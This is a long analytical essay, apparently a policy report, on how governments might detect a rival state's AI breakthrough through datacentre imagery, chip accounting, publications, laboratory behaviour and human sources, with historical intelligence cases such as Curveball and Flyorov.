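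These figures apply to owners who make no effort to hide their sites. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly predicts that even inspectors would struggle against strong operational security. The uncertainty is large because agencies keep secret what they can achieve by combining all their methods.

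### What looks the same from outside

Power records are no better than photographs for identifying AI. A datacentre draws a large, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power after hours. But many other facilities also run around the clock. The table combines the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected.

| Size of AI site | Other users with a similar load | Known numbers |
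|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | Ordinary datacentres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and universities | 335 to 1,325 datacentres worldwide above this size; 137 American cryptocurrency mines of various sizes |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents (1 MW) | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 datacentres worldwide above this size |
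| 100 H100-equivalents (0.1 MW) | Medium-sized businesses with refrigeration or night-time operations | 10,000 to 30,000 datacentres worldwide above this size; millions of American businesses |

The datacentre counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought it was probably too low because it left out many company-owned and Chinese sites. Construction since then will have raised the actual numbers further.

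A photograph is enough to rule out a smelter or a paper mill. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out because, like AI sites, they are buildings full of chips with cooling equipment and substations. The 137 American mines have a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW. Based on power alone, the average mine could be mistaken for an AI site with 75,000 H100-equivalents.

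Thermal images help show whether a site is running, but hot chips look much the same whatever they are calculating. SatVu (2025), a thermal satellite imaging company, advertised its product with an image of activity inside a "major U.S. data centre" in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu said in its announcement that the owner is a bitcoin mining company, but nobody would tell a foreign analyst the same about a site in a closed region.

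Ordinary cloud computing is the hardest case. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI datacentres from other kinds. Even if they could, most AI datacentres would have nothing to do with a breakthrough. Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* reports that China is building a network of more than 250 AI datacentres. If one of 250 housed a breakthrough and analysts had no other information, each site would have a 0.4% chance of being the right one.

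China would have the same trouble watching the United States. If Beijing had set a trigger at 600,000 H100-equivalents on a single site, it would have gone off at least five times, since Epoch AI lists sites above that size for SpaceXAI, Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. American companies have ordinary commercial reasons to build on this scale, so the trigger would mostly have tracked their spending.

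### Counting chips instead of buildings

Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so government analysts can also add up production and subtract the chips whose owners they know. The number left over could reveal a hidden project even if nobody had found its building.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and it depends heavily on their guess about how many more chips could be traced.

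Missing chips are poor evidence that a hidden cluster exists. A million of them could be scattered among thousands of small companies, sitting in warehouses, or held until a building is finished.

Smuggling makes estimates of a rival's computing power less certain, particularly for China. Epoch AI made one estimate of smuggling from evidence that chips were diverted from the legal supply chain and another from evidence that they were resold. Its range for all compute smuggled to China through 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If all those chips were at one site, it would be about a quarter the size of Colossus 2 at the low end of the range and the largest in the world at the high end.

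Public records document only a tiny part of the illicit trade in AI chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that were diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose ultimate owners may have ties to China, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Bloomberg's reporting implied that Megaspeed's Malaysian datacentres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. Even if all the missing chips went to China, the shortfall would not show whether they went to a military laboratory or to an internet company that wanted faster servers.

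Planning documents have caused alarm about chips that nobody had yet bought. Tom's Hardware reported that permit filings for 39 Chinese datacentres specified 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Completing every project would have meant buying more than 14,000 servers, worth billions of dollars on the black market. The filings are good evidence of what the developers wanted, but an analyst who added 115,000 chips to China's total would have counted planned purchases as deliveries.

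### How much a covert project could hide

The most specific public estimate of a hidden Chinese project comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips into datacentres that both can audit. It estimated with 80% confidence that China could withhold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence.

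The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out its side of Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and investigators would trace older ones through manufacturers' customer records. No such agreement exists, so the estimate does not measure how much China could hide today. Without the inspectors and the records, the share could well be larger.

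Even a small share of the world's compute would be a lot of hardware. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The upper end is more than twice the size of any single site in Epoch's database today. The AI Futures Project still expects a hidden project to move slowly, because in the version of the scenario where China cheats, the Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents while research elsewhere has about 100 million. Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That conclusion depends on the agreement also slowing the spread of better algorithms, which a hidden project could otherwise copy.

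American officials who lack "unambiguous evidence" might still have plenty of ambiguous evidence, such as a late delivery, a gap in a company's accounts or an unexplained building. Some of it would turn up even if China had hidden nothing. Officials who know that up to 1.4% could be missing may be tempted to read each of these as a sign of the missing share, and no search could prove them wrong.

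### What the chips are doing

Even a government with an exact count of its rival's chips would not know what they were being used for. Companies use the same chips to train new models, run experiments and answer customers' questions, and can reassign them without altering the building. If a company switched half its chips from customer service to research at night, satellite images would not show the change.

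Even if observers knew that the chips were training a model, they could not tell from the power use whether it was a breakthrough. Two training runs of the same size use about the same power, whether they produce a slightly better chatbot or a system that can replace its own developers.

The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear would consist largely of thousands of copies of a finished model doing research, so training may not be the activity to look for. Running those copies is the same kind of work as serving customers, and from outside a recursion might look like heavy customer use of a popular product.

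Instruments inside a datacentre could provide better evidence. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes meters that would record a facility's power use in enough detail to infer what type of work was running, without revealing the data. But a rival would have to let somebody install them, and IFP calls the technology immature, with barely 50 people in the world working on it by some optimistic counts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that outsiders can't observe the network traffic that would reveal a large training run, because it never leaves the building.

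IFP's 2026 report on automated AI research recommends that American intelligence agencies find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they are using it. The agencies would do this using satellites, infrared sensors, intercepted signals, human sources and chip accounting. Most of these are what arms controllers call national technical means, the tools a state can use without the other side's cooperation. IFP models this on how American agencies track fissile material in support of international nuclear inspectors.

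Agencies could learn a good deal about where a rival's compute is by tracking chips, which, like enriched uranium, come from a few specialised plants. Finding out how the rival uses that compute is much harder. A secret stock of highly enriched uranium is alarming in itself because the material has few peaceful uses, but almost every AI chip has an innocent use. Agencies that had located all the compute would still depend on human sources and intercepted messages to learn what it was being used for.

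Monitoring compute can be more useful for ruling out a breakthrough than for confirming one. Suppose that 95% of breakthroughs would come from a state with a very large cluster, and that the rival has such a cluster in 80% of the quarters without a breakthrough. If the probability of a breakthrough is initially 1%, seeing the cluster raises it only to about 1.2%, while establishing that the rival has no such cluster lowers it to about 0.25%. Ruling out a breakthrough this way works only if the search was thorough and a breakthrough still needs a very large cluster.

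Better algorithms are reducing the need for large computing sites, which are easier to detect. An older CNAS projection had the cost of training a model of a given ability falling about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, so the number of H100-equivalents needed would fall more slowly than the cost. Even if that number only halved each year, a task that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents now would need about 6,000 in four years, below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites mostly detectable.

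A government could respond by lowering its threshold for suspicion, but this would cause many more false alarms. Lowering it from 10 MW to 0.1 MW would increase the number of datacentres to examine from perhaps a thousand to tens of thousands, and many supermarkets would also exceed the new threshold. If the government kept the old threshold, it would miss the small sites that had become dangerous and continue to flag large ones, which companies are building faster than ever for their customers.

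## Publications, released models and laboratory behaviour

Photographs of a datacentre reveal little about what its AI can do, but companies often publish information about their AI's abilities. They describe their methods in papers, sell access to their models and sometimes let anyone download them. Outsiders can collect this evidence cheaply and test some of it. But each company decides what to publish and when, and most want to look impressive. When a company publishes nothing, analysts have to guess from its behaviour.

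### DeepSeek-R1

R1, the model that surprised American officials in January 2025, had taken shape in public over the previous year. Its developer, DeepSeek, a laboratory funded by a Chinese hedge fund, published the training method behind it in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. In May DeepSeek described DeepSeek-V2, which cost 42.5% less to train than an earlier DeepSeek model. In November it made a preview of R1 available. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The preview came ten weeks after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first well-known model of this kind. On 26 December DeepSeek released V3, the general-purpose model from which it built R1. The accompanying paper mentioned R1 by name and gave the cost of training V3.

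DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, free to download. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, wiping out nearly $600 billion in market value, because investors feared that good AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. President Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry. Arnold's article in AI Frontiers cites a report that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that the intelligence agencies had not warned them.

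Much of the shock came from a training cost of about $5.6 million, which many people misread. The figure was for V3, and DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, or roughly two months' work for 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The V3 paper said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips. DeepSeek did not disclose the extra cost of turning V3 into R1, which it put at $294,000, until September 2025. Commentators who compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending were comparing one training run with entire budgets.

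In late January 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that V3 was roughly on trend. He wrote that it performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. Amodei was a competitor arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play the model down. But his estimate fits the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI later measured between Chinese and American models. R1's gap was shorter than that average, at only four months after o1-preview.

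R1 was a real achievement and showed that a Chinese laboratory could quickly reproduce a new American technique, but it did not put China ahead. An official who concluded in January that China had taken the lead would have raised a false alarm. Anyone who had read the December paper would have had little reason to be surprised, and surprise among people who have not been reading a rival's publications is poor evidence of a breakthrough.

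### Overstated research claims

Anyone could download R1 and test it, so people soon measured its quality instead of arguing about it. Other Chinese announcements have been harder to check and have turned out weaker than they sounded.

In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion, and headlines reported a Chinese model ten times as large. But GPT-3 used all its parameters on every piece of text, while Wu Dao 2.0 was a "mixture of experts", which uses only a fraction of them at a time, so the two counts were not comparable. The academy published work on some of the components but never gave outsiders a full model to compare with GPT-3. An analyst who treated parameter count as a measure of ability would have concluded that China was well ahead a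 year and a half before ChatGPT was released.

Claims about quantum computers have caused similar alarm. RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a much larger one. In December 2022 Bao Yan and colleagues, a Chinese team, used ten qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to help factor a 48-bit number, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. They estimated that 372 qubits could break an RSA key of the ordinary 2,048-bit length, but they had not shown that their method would stay fast as the numbers grew. The danger still seemed immediate because IBM had announced a 433-qubit processor the month before.

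In October 2024 newspapers reported that researchers at Shanghai University had used a Canadian-built quantum machine to attack military-grade encryption. The researchers had factored a 22-bit number. Such a number is at most about 4.2 million, so anyone can factor it by trying the 309 primes below 2,048.

Both quantum papers described real experiments, but the alarm came from extrapolating a small demonstration to a far larger problem. Analysts can make the same mistake with AI when a company announces that a model has helped to build itself. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that MiniMax claims its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training. A model can "assist" by tidying a data file or by designing the next model, so the claim alone doesn't establish whether M2.7 would meet the threshold of a plan that authorises sabotage once a rival's AI does its own research.

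High test scores can also mislead when a model has learned from a competitor's answers, a technique called distillation. It has many legitimate uses, but American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing it at scale without permission. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS cites an estimate that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. By comparison, Epoch AI estimated that one stage of R1's training, in which the model imitated good solutions, used 6.4 billion tokens.

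A model trained by distillation may score well even if its developer could not go any further alone. A Chinese model that nearly matches American ones is therefore weaker evidence that China is about to pull ahead, though how much weaker is unknown. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, and lag on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would a decision to use scarce compute on the skills that customers pay for, and CNAS concedes that outsiders cannot tell the two apart. CNAS also fears that copied skills could help Chinese laboratories reach the point at which AI speeds up their own research. They could then take the lead without first having caught up on their own.

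### What stays unpublished, and for how long

On 18 October 2026 one of OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the company had a computer-checked version the next day. It then asked outside experts how to handle the result and, on 26 October, followed their advice to publish the proof directly.

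An outsider could not have known about this proof during those eight days, but the ability behind it was already publicly known. Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that OpenAI had released ten AI-generated results at the start of August. On 6 October the company published an internal model's work on 372 open problems; the model had attempted about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and that by 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. An analyst who read all this would have expected more major proofs soon, but could not have said which ones.

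Readers could check the proofs line by line, but the unpublished methods mattered more for judging whether OpenAI was near a breakthrough. Only ten of the proofs came with the instructions given to the model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the system was a step towards AGI or a clever technique that worked only where a computer can check the answer.

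Whole models can stay hidden for much longer than eight days. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. Seven months is also the average gap between American and Chinese models. If one country's companies hold their models back and the other's do not, comparisons of released models could therefore be wrong by as much as the lead they measure.

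A later disclosure, on 22 November 2026, concerned how fast OpenAI's research was moving. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. The loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that laboratories rarely share such figures. Pachocki hoped that laboratories would use the measure to agree on limits, but he acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the data would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

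Two days later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, in which Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Before the disclosure, outsiders were unsure whether pretraining was still improving. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that it was. Some hints were already public. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Many observers also believed that the company had failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before that. On this reading, the curve bends because OpenAI was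 catching up on delayed work. However, gw pieced these hints together after seeing the graph, which made them much easier to recognise, and nobody outside the company could have worked out the size of the change.

Public tests would not have revealed it either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that two indices of tested ability show no break at the point where the loss does. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. Anyone following those indices would have seen rapid progress in early 2026 but no sudden change.

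It is unclear which measure would have misled a watching government. Loss can miss large improvements because it doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards good answers. The loss curve may also contain errors. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. A government that had stolen the loss figures in March might have mistaken a real change in one part of training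 for an overall breakthrough.

Anthropic's progress was somewhat easier to follow from outside. In July 2026 the company said its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, inferred that AI had more than doubled what an individual researcher could do. Earlier, when Anthropic's Mythos model was new, Todd looked at benchmarks, revenue and the price of compute in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and judged that the productivity gain was probably too small to speed up progress much.

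METR published better evidence in November, in a study for which Anthropic had given it unusual access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the study as finding that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI. Anthropic redacted parts of the report. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic also disclosed in its filing for a sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

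Any foreign government could read that filing. Companies that want to sell shares to the public must disclose such information to investors, but a privately funded laboratory such as DeepSeek need not. Beijing can therefore get evidence about some American laboratories from public filings, while Washington would have to get similar evidence about a privately funded Chinese laboratory by other means.

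A publicly visible acceleration in AI progress may have an ordinary cause. On Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic may have mastered the same technique a year later. If so, automated research and catching up with a competitor would produce the same acceleration, and the acceleration alone would barely help an observer tell them apart.

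A government that tracks only the best model in the world could miss a laboratory that is speeding up behind the leaders. From the end of March 2025 to early March 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set every record on the Epoch AI index, so the list of record-holders did not show Anthropic's improvement. A rival state's laboratory could speed up unnoticed in the same way.

### The physicists who stopped publishing

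In April 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a 29-year-old Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. Two years earlier Flyorov had helped to discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. When he looked through foreign journals for responses, he found none, and the leading researchers on nuclear fission had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working in secret.

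In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov correctly inferred from the absence of new fission papers that the United States was working on a bomb. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission, and by 1942 the government was organising a bomb project. His inference was strong because physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, and academics normally want credit for their discoveries. Many physicists had moved to wartime radar work, but that could not easily explain why such an exciting subject had disappeared from the journals so soon.

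Still, the silence showed only that the work had become secret, not how far it had got. The Americans did not test a bomb until July 1945. Flyorov had noticed the same silence in Germany, whose project never came close to producing a weapon. If he had told Stalin that a foreign bomb was imminent, he would have been wrong about both countries. Stalin also had reports from spies in Britain, so the letter was not his only reason to restart Soviet work on uranium.

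In AI, silence is much weaker evidence of a breakthrough, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training method, citing both competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Suppose a laboratory is secretive in 90% of the quarters in which it makes a breakthrough and in 60% of the other quarters. Observing secrecy would then raise the estimated probability of a breakthrough from 1% to only about 1.5%.

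A sudden silence from a company that usually publishes would be more informative. If DeepSeek stopped releasing papers and models on reasoning but kept publishing on other subjects, an analyst might guess that this would happen in half of the quarters with a breakthrough and 5% of those without one. The probability of a breakthrough would then rise from 1% to about 9%. Those rates are invented, and the 5% could easily be too low, because companies have other reasons to withhold their work. Alibaba kept its largest 2025 model, Qwen3-Max, closed and sold access to it, which is a normal way to earn money from an expensive product. A laboratory might also go quiet because the government told it to, or because its latest model was a disappointment.

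### The Q* rumours

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without giving a clear reason. He returned within a week. Reuters then reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Some staff thought the project, called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), might be a step towards AGI. The report described only one ability, solving mathematics problems at primary school level. A source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter.

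The dismissal made the rumour more persuasive than it deserved to be, because a frightening discovery would have explained why a board would remove the head of such a successful AI company. A quarrel would also have explained it. A law firm that reviewed the episode concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

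The name Q* referred to real research. In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, which other reports linked to o1, the reasoning model OpenAI announced that September. OpenAI said o1 scored 74% on a mathematics exam for gifted American school pupils, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. This was a large advance, and Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o with o3, o1's successor, shows how much the technique achieved.

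But o1 was not an AI breakthrough, because it could not do most intellectual work or run a laboratory's research, and R1 followed it within months. If Beijing had acted on the rumours in November 2023, it would have been responding to a false alarm about a real project. Waiting ten months would have let its analysts test the product themselves, but they could not have known in advance that waiting would be safe.

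### Travel limits, security, hiring and restricted release

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. According to The Information, some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. The timing suggests that officials were reacting to the fame R1 had just brought DeepSeek, although a state that had made a breakthrough would also want to keep its scientists at home. Officials might have feared that staff would reveal trade secrets or accept jobs abroad. They also remembered that Canada had arrested a Huawei executive at America's request in 2018. More than a year after the reports, CAISI still put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the frontier. Travel limits are decent evidence that a government values a laboratory, but they reveal little about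 what the laboratory has built.

Tighter security is even more common. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had isolated some of its systems from the internet, introduced fingerprint checks and restricted what employees could learn about one another's projects. The company had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models that January, so it had an obvious reason to worry about theft. OpenAI had also been secretive about a real advance, reportedly allowing only approved staff to discuss o1 in shared offices during its development. Yet any company would guard a product that competitors might copy. An analyst could learn more from measures that went beyond protecting a product, such as soldiers taking over the site or staff moving into guarded housing. Even then, a government might only have decided that the laboratory was important.

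Unusual hiring can be a sign that a laboratory has fallen behind. In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to recruit researchers from its competitors for a new superintelligence laboratory, with signing bonuses that Altman said reached $100 million. It also paid over $14 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, whose head came to lead the effort. Meta spent this money because its Llama 4 models had disappointed users that spring, but a foreign analyst could easily have mistaken the spending for a sign that it was about to pull ahead. A hiring freeze is also ambiguous, because a laboratory that stops recruiting programmers may have automated their work or may be short of money.

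When a company withholds a finished model or offers it only to selected customers, outsiders at least know that it exists. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 now looks primitive. But the proofs of October 2026 came from an extraordinarily capable model that OpenAI had not released. Companies may also hold a model back because it costs too much to run, lawyers are still reviewing it, or they lack the chips to serve everyone. A restricted release is a reason to find out what the model can do, and outsiders may be able to do this by questioning the customers who have it.

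Silence, travel limits, tighter security and a restricted release are unlikely to be independent signals, because a single theft could lead a laboratory to adopt all four in the same month. Even if they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would raise the probability of a breakthrough only from 1% to about 5%.

Behaviour that costs a company money would be harder to explain away. If a laboratory stopped selling a popular model and moved the chips to its own research, it would lose revenue and its customers would notice at once. It might do this because it expected its AI's research to be worth more than the sales, which is how an intelligence recursion might begin. It might also withdraw the model because of a dangerous fault, a lawsuit or a government order. Outsiders would see the same closed service in each case and would have to learn the reason from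 somebody inside.

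## Defectors, informants and intercepted messages

The best argument for human sources is that somebody inside a laboratory could explain why it had closed a popular service. Insiders can reveal what a project is for and whether it works, whereas a satellite shows only the building. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a Soviet biological weapons programme spread across institutes that looked like civilian laboratories. Western agencies had suspected a programme but had badly underestimated it. Photographs could not have corrected them, because research on plague as a weapon looks the same from above as research on vaccines.

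An insider at an AI laboratory could confirm a breakthrough that no photograph would reveal. He could also end a false alarm by explaining that a huge order of chips was for a chatbot. But human sources lie, exaggerate and misunderstand, and their reports usually pass through several people before officials read them.

### From a remark to a report

Analysts should first establish a source's access, meaning whether the source saw something firsthand or only heard about it. Motive matters too, because someone who wants money or asylum has a reason to produce dramatic news, and a paid informant has a reason to keep producing it. A record of accurate earlier reports would also help, but a new defector has none.

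The source talks to a handler, the intelligence officer who manages him. The handler may ask leading questions, or play down the source's faults because the handler's career depends on the source. Somebody then translates the notes. The Chinese phrase for AGI is ambiguous, so one translator's choice could make a routine product sound like AGI and cause a false alarm. Finally, an analyst condenses the report for officials who may read only a paragraph.

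An employee's guess can become a forecast about a whole laboratory as it is passed along, even if nobody lies. Suppose an engineer hears a colleague say that a new model could probably do his job by the summer. The engineer's handler writes that staff expect the model to replace them by the summer. An analyst then cites a "well-placed source" as saying that AI will take over the laboratory's research within months.

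Many agencies grade the source and the information separately to limit this kind of damage. The American military uses a letter from A to E for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 5 for the information, with F and 6 for cases that nobody can judge. Separate grades allow for an honest source who passes on a false rumour, or a liar who repeats something true. A first-time defector with an exciting story that nobody can check would still get F6.

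### Curveball

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks, but these laboratories did not exist. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from him. American agencies relied largely on his word when they declared with "high confidence" in October 2002 that Iraq had biological weapons.

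President Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb to find out how the intelligence agencies had been so wrong about Iraq's weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* describes Curveball's story as the centrepiece of the commission's 2005 report. The commission concluded that having no human sources is better than "being seduced by a human source who is telling lies".

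Curveball invented his access to the secret programme. He said he was present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records later showed he was outside Iraq at the time. The office where he claimed to have worked on the programme had dismissed him in 1995. His likely motive was asylum, and a CIA officer noticed that he became less helpful once he had permission to stay.

American officials could have discovered some of this earlier if they had questioned him, but the Germans refused to allow it, saying that he would not talk to Americans and spoke no English. An American official who met him once, in May 2000, found that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. The Pentagon's service did not try to check him because it regarded itself as a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts. But the analysts could judge only whether his story was technically plausible,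 and a trained chemical engineer could invent a plausible one.

Curveball's German handlers later told the Los Angeles Times that his information was often vague and mostly second-hand, and that they had made clear they could not confirm it. Officially, their service continued to support him. A CIA division chief recalled a lunch in autumn 2002 at which a German representative called Curveball "crazy" and possibly a fabricator. The representative added that his service would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment.

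These doubts came up at a CIA meeting on 19 December 2002. One officer argued that nobody should rely on Curveball because nobody had vetted him. An analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The aide who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the expert and wrote a memorandum that played down the doubts. One reason it listed for trusting Curveball was that American contractors had reproduced his design and found that it worked, although this showed only that such a laboratory was possible.

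The objections became milder as officials wrote them down and passed them to their superiors, and senior officials later disagreed about who had heard them. The commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had warned Secretary of State Colin Powell before he presented Curveball's story to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

Satellite images had already contradicted Curveball in 2001. They showed a wall at a site he had described, across the route that he said the trucks used. Analysts set the problem aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool them. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency concluded that he had made up his reports.

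### How one source became four

At the UN Security Council's *4701st meeting* (2003), Powell described Curveball as an eyewitness and said that three other sources had corroborated him. But Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the mobile laboratories, and the others only one each. One of the three later took back his account. Another was an Iraqi major whom the Pentagon's intelligence service had declared a fabricator in May 2002. The service had not withdrawn his report or attached the warning to it, so analysts were using the report again by July. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Powell's claim relied mainly on information the CIA had obtained indirectly from Curveball.

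The official estimate of October 2002 had blurred the same distinction by attributing its claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. It also called Curveball "credible". Analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought that they trusted him.

In circular reporting, one piece of information arrives by several routes and so appears to be independently confirmed. In late 2001 and early 2002, an allied service sent the CIA three reports about an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger, all based on the same forged documents. The forgers had dated one meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. International inspectors recognised the forgery as soon as they examined the papers, but the CIA had left copies unchecked for months.

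The evidence for Curveball's story was similarly circular. After the invasion, troops found two trailers that analysts took for the mobile laboratories he had described. He looked at photographs of the trailers and said some components resembled those in his account. Investigators later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

An AI rumour could easily multiply in this way. Researchers at different companies know one another, journalists quote them anonymously, and forecasters adjust their estimates after reading the news. An embassy report, a newspaper story and a jump in a forecasting site's estimate might all begin with one engineer's remark at dinner. The story and the estimate would then add no evidence to the embassy report.

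### Hussein Kamel

Hussein Kamel was a far better source than Curveball. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. Two weeks later, inspectors from UNSCOM, the UN commission for disarming Iraq, and the International Atomic Energy Agency questioned him for about three hours. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records him saying that he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons, and that the biological weapons, missiles and nuclear programme were gone too. After the 2003 invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s.

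Some of what he said was wrong. He told the inspectors that the destruction had happened after they arrived in Iraq, then moments later said it had happened before. He also denied that Iraq had started a crash project in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel, although the Iraqi government had just admitted it. His account of his own conduct was suspiciously flattering. Fischer, in *Inside Saddam’s Brutal Regime*, reports him saying that he had defected for the good of his country. Fischer thinks he was almost certainly lying when he denied having met CIA officials.

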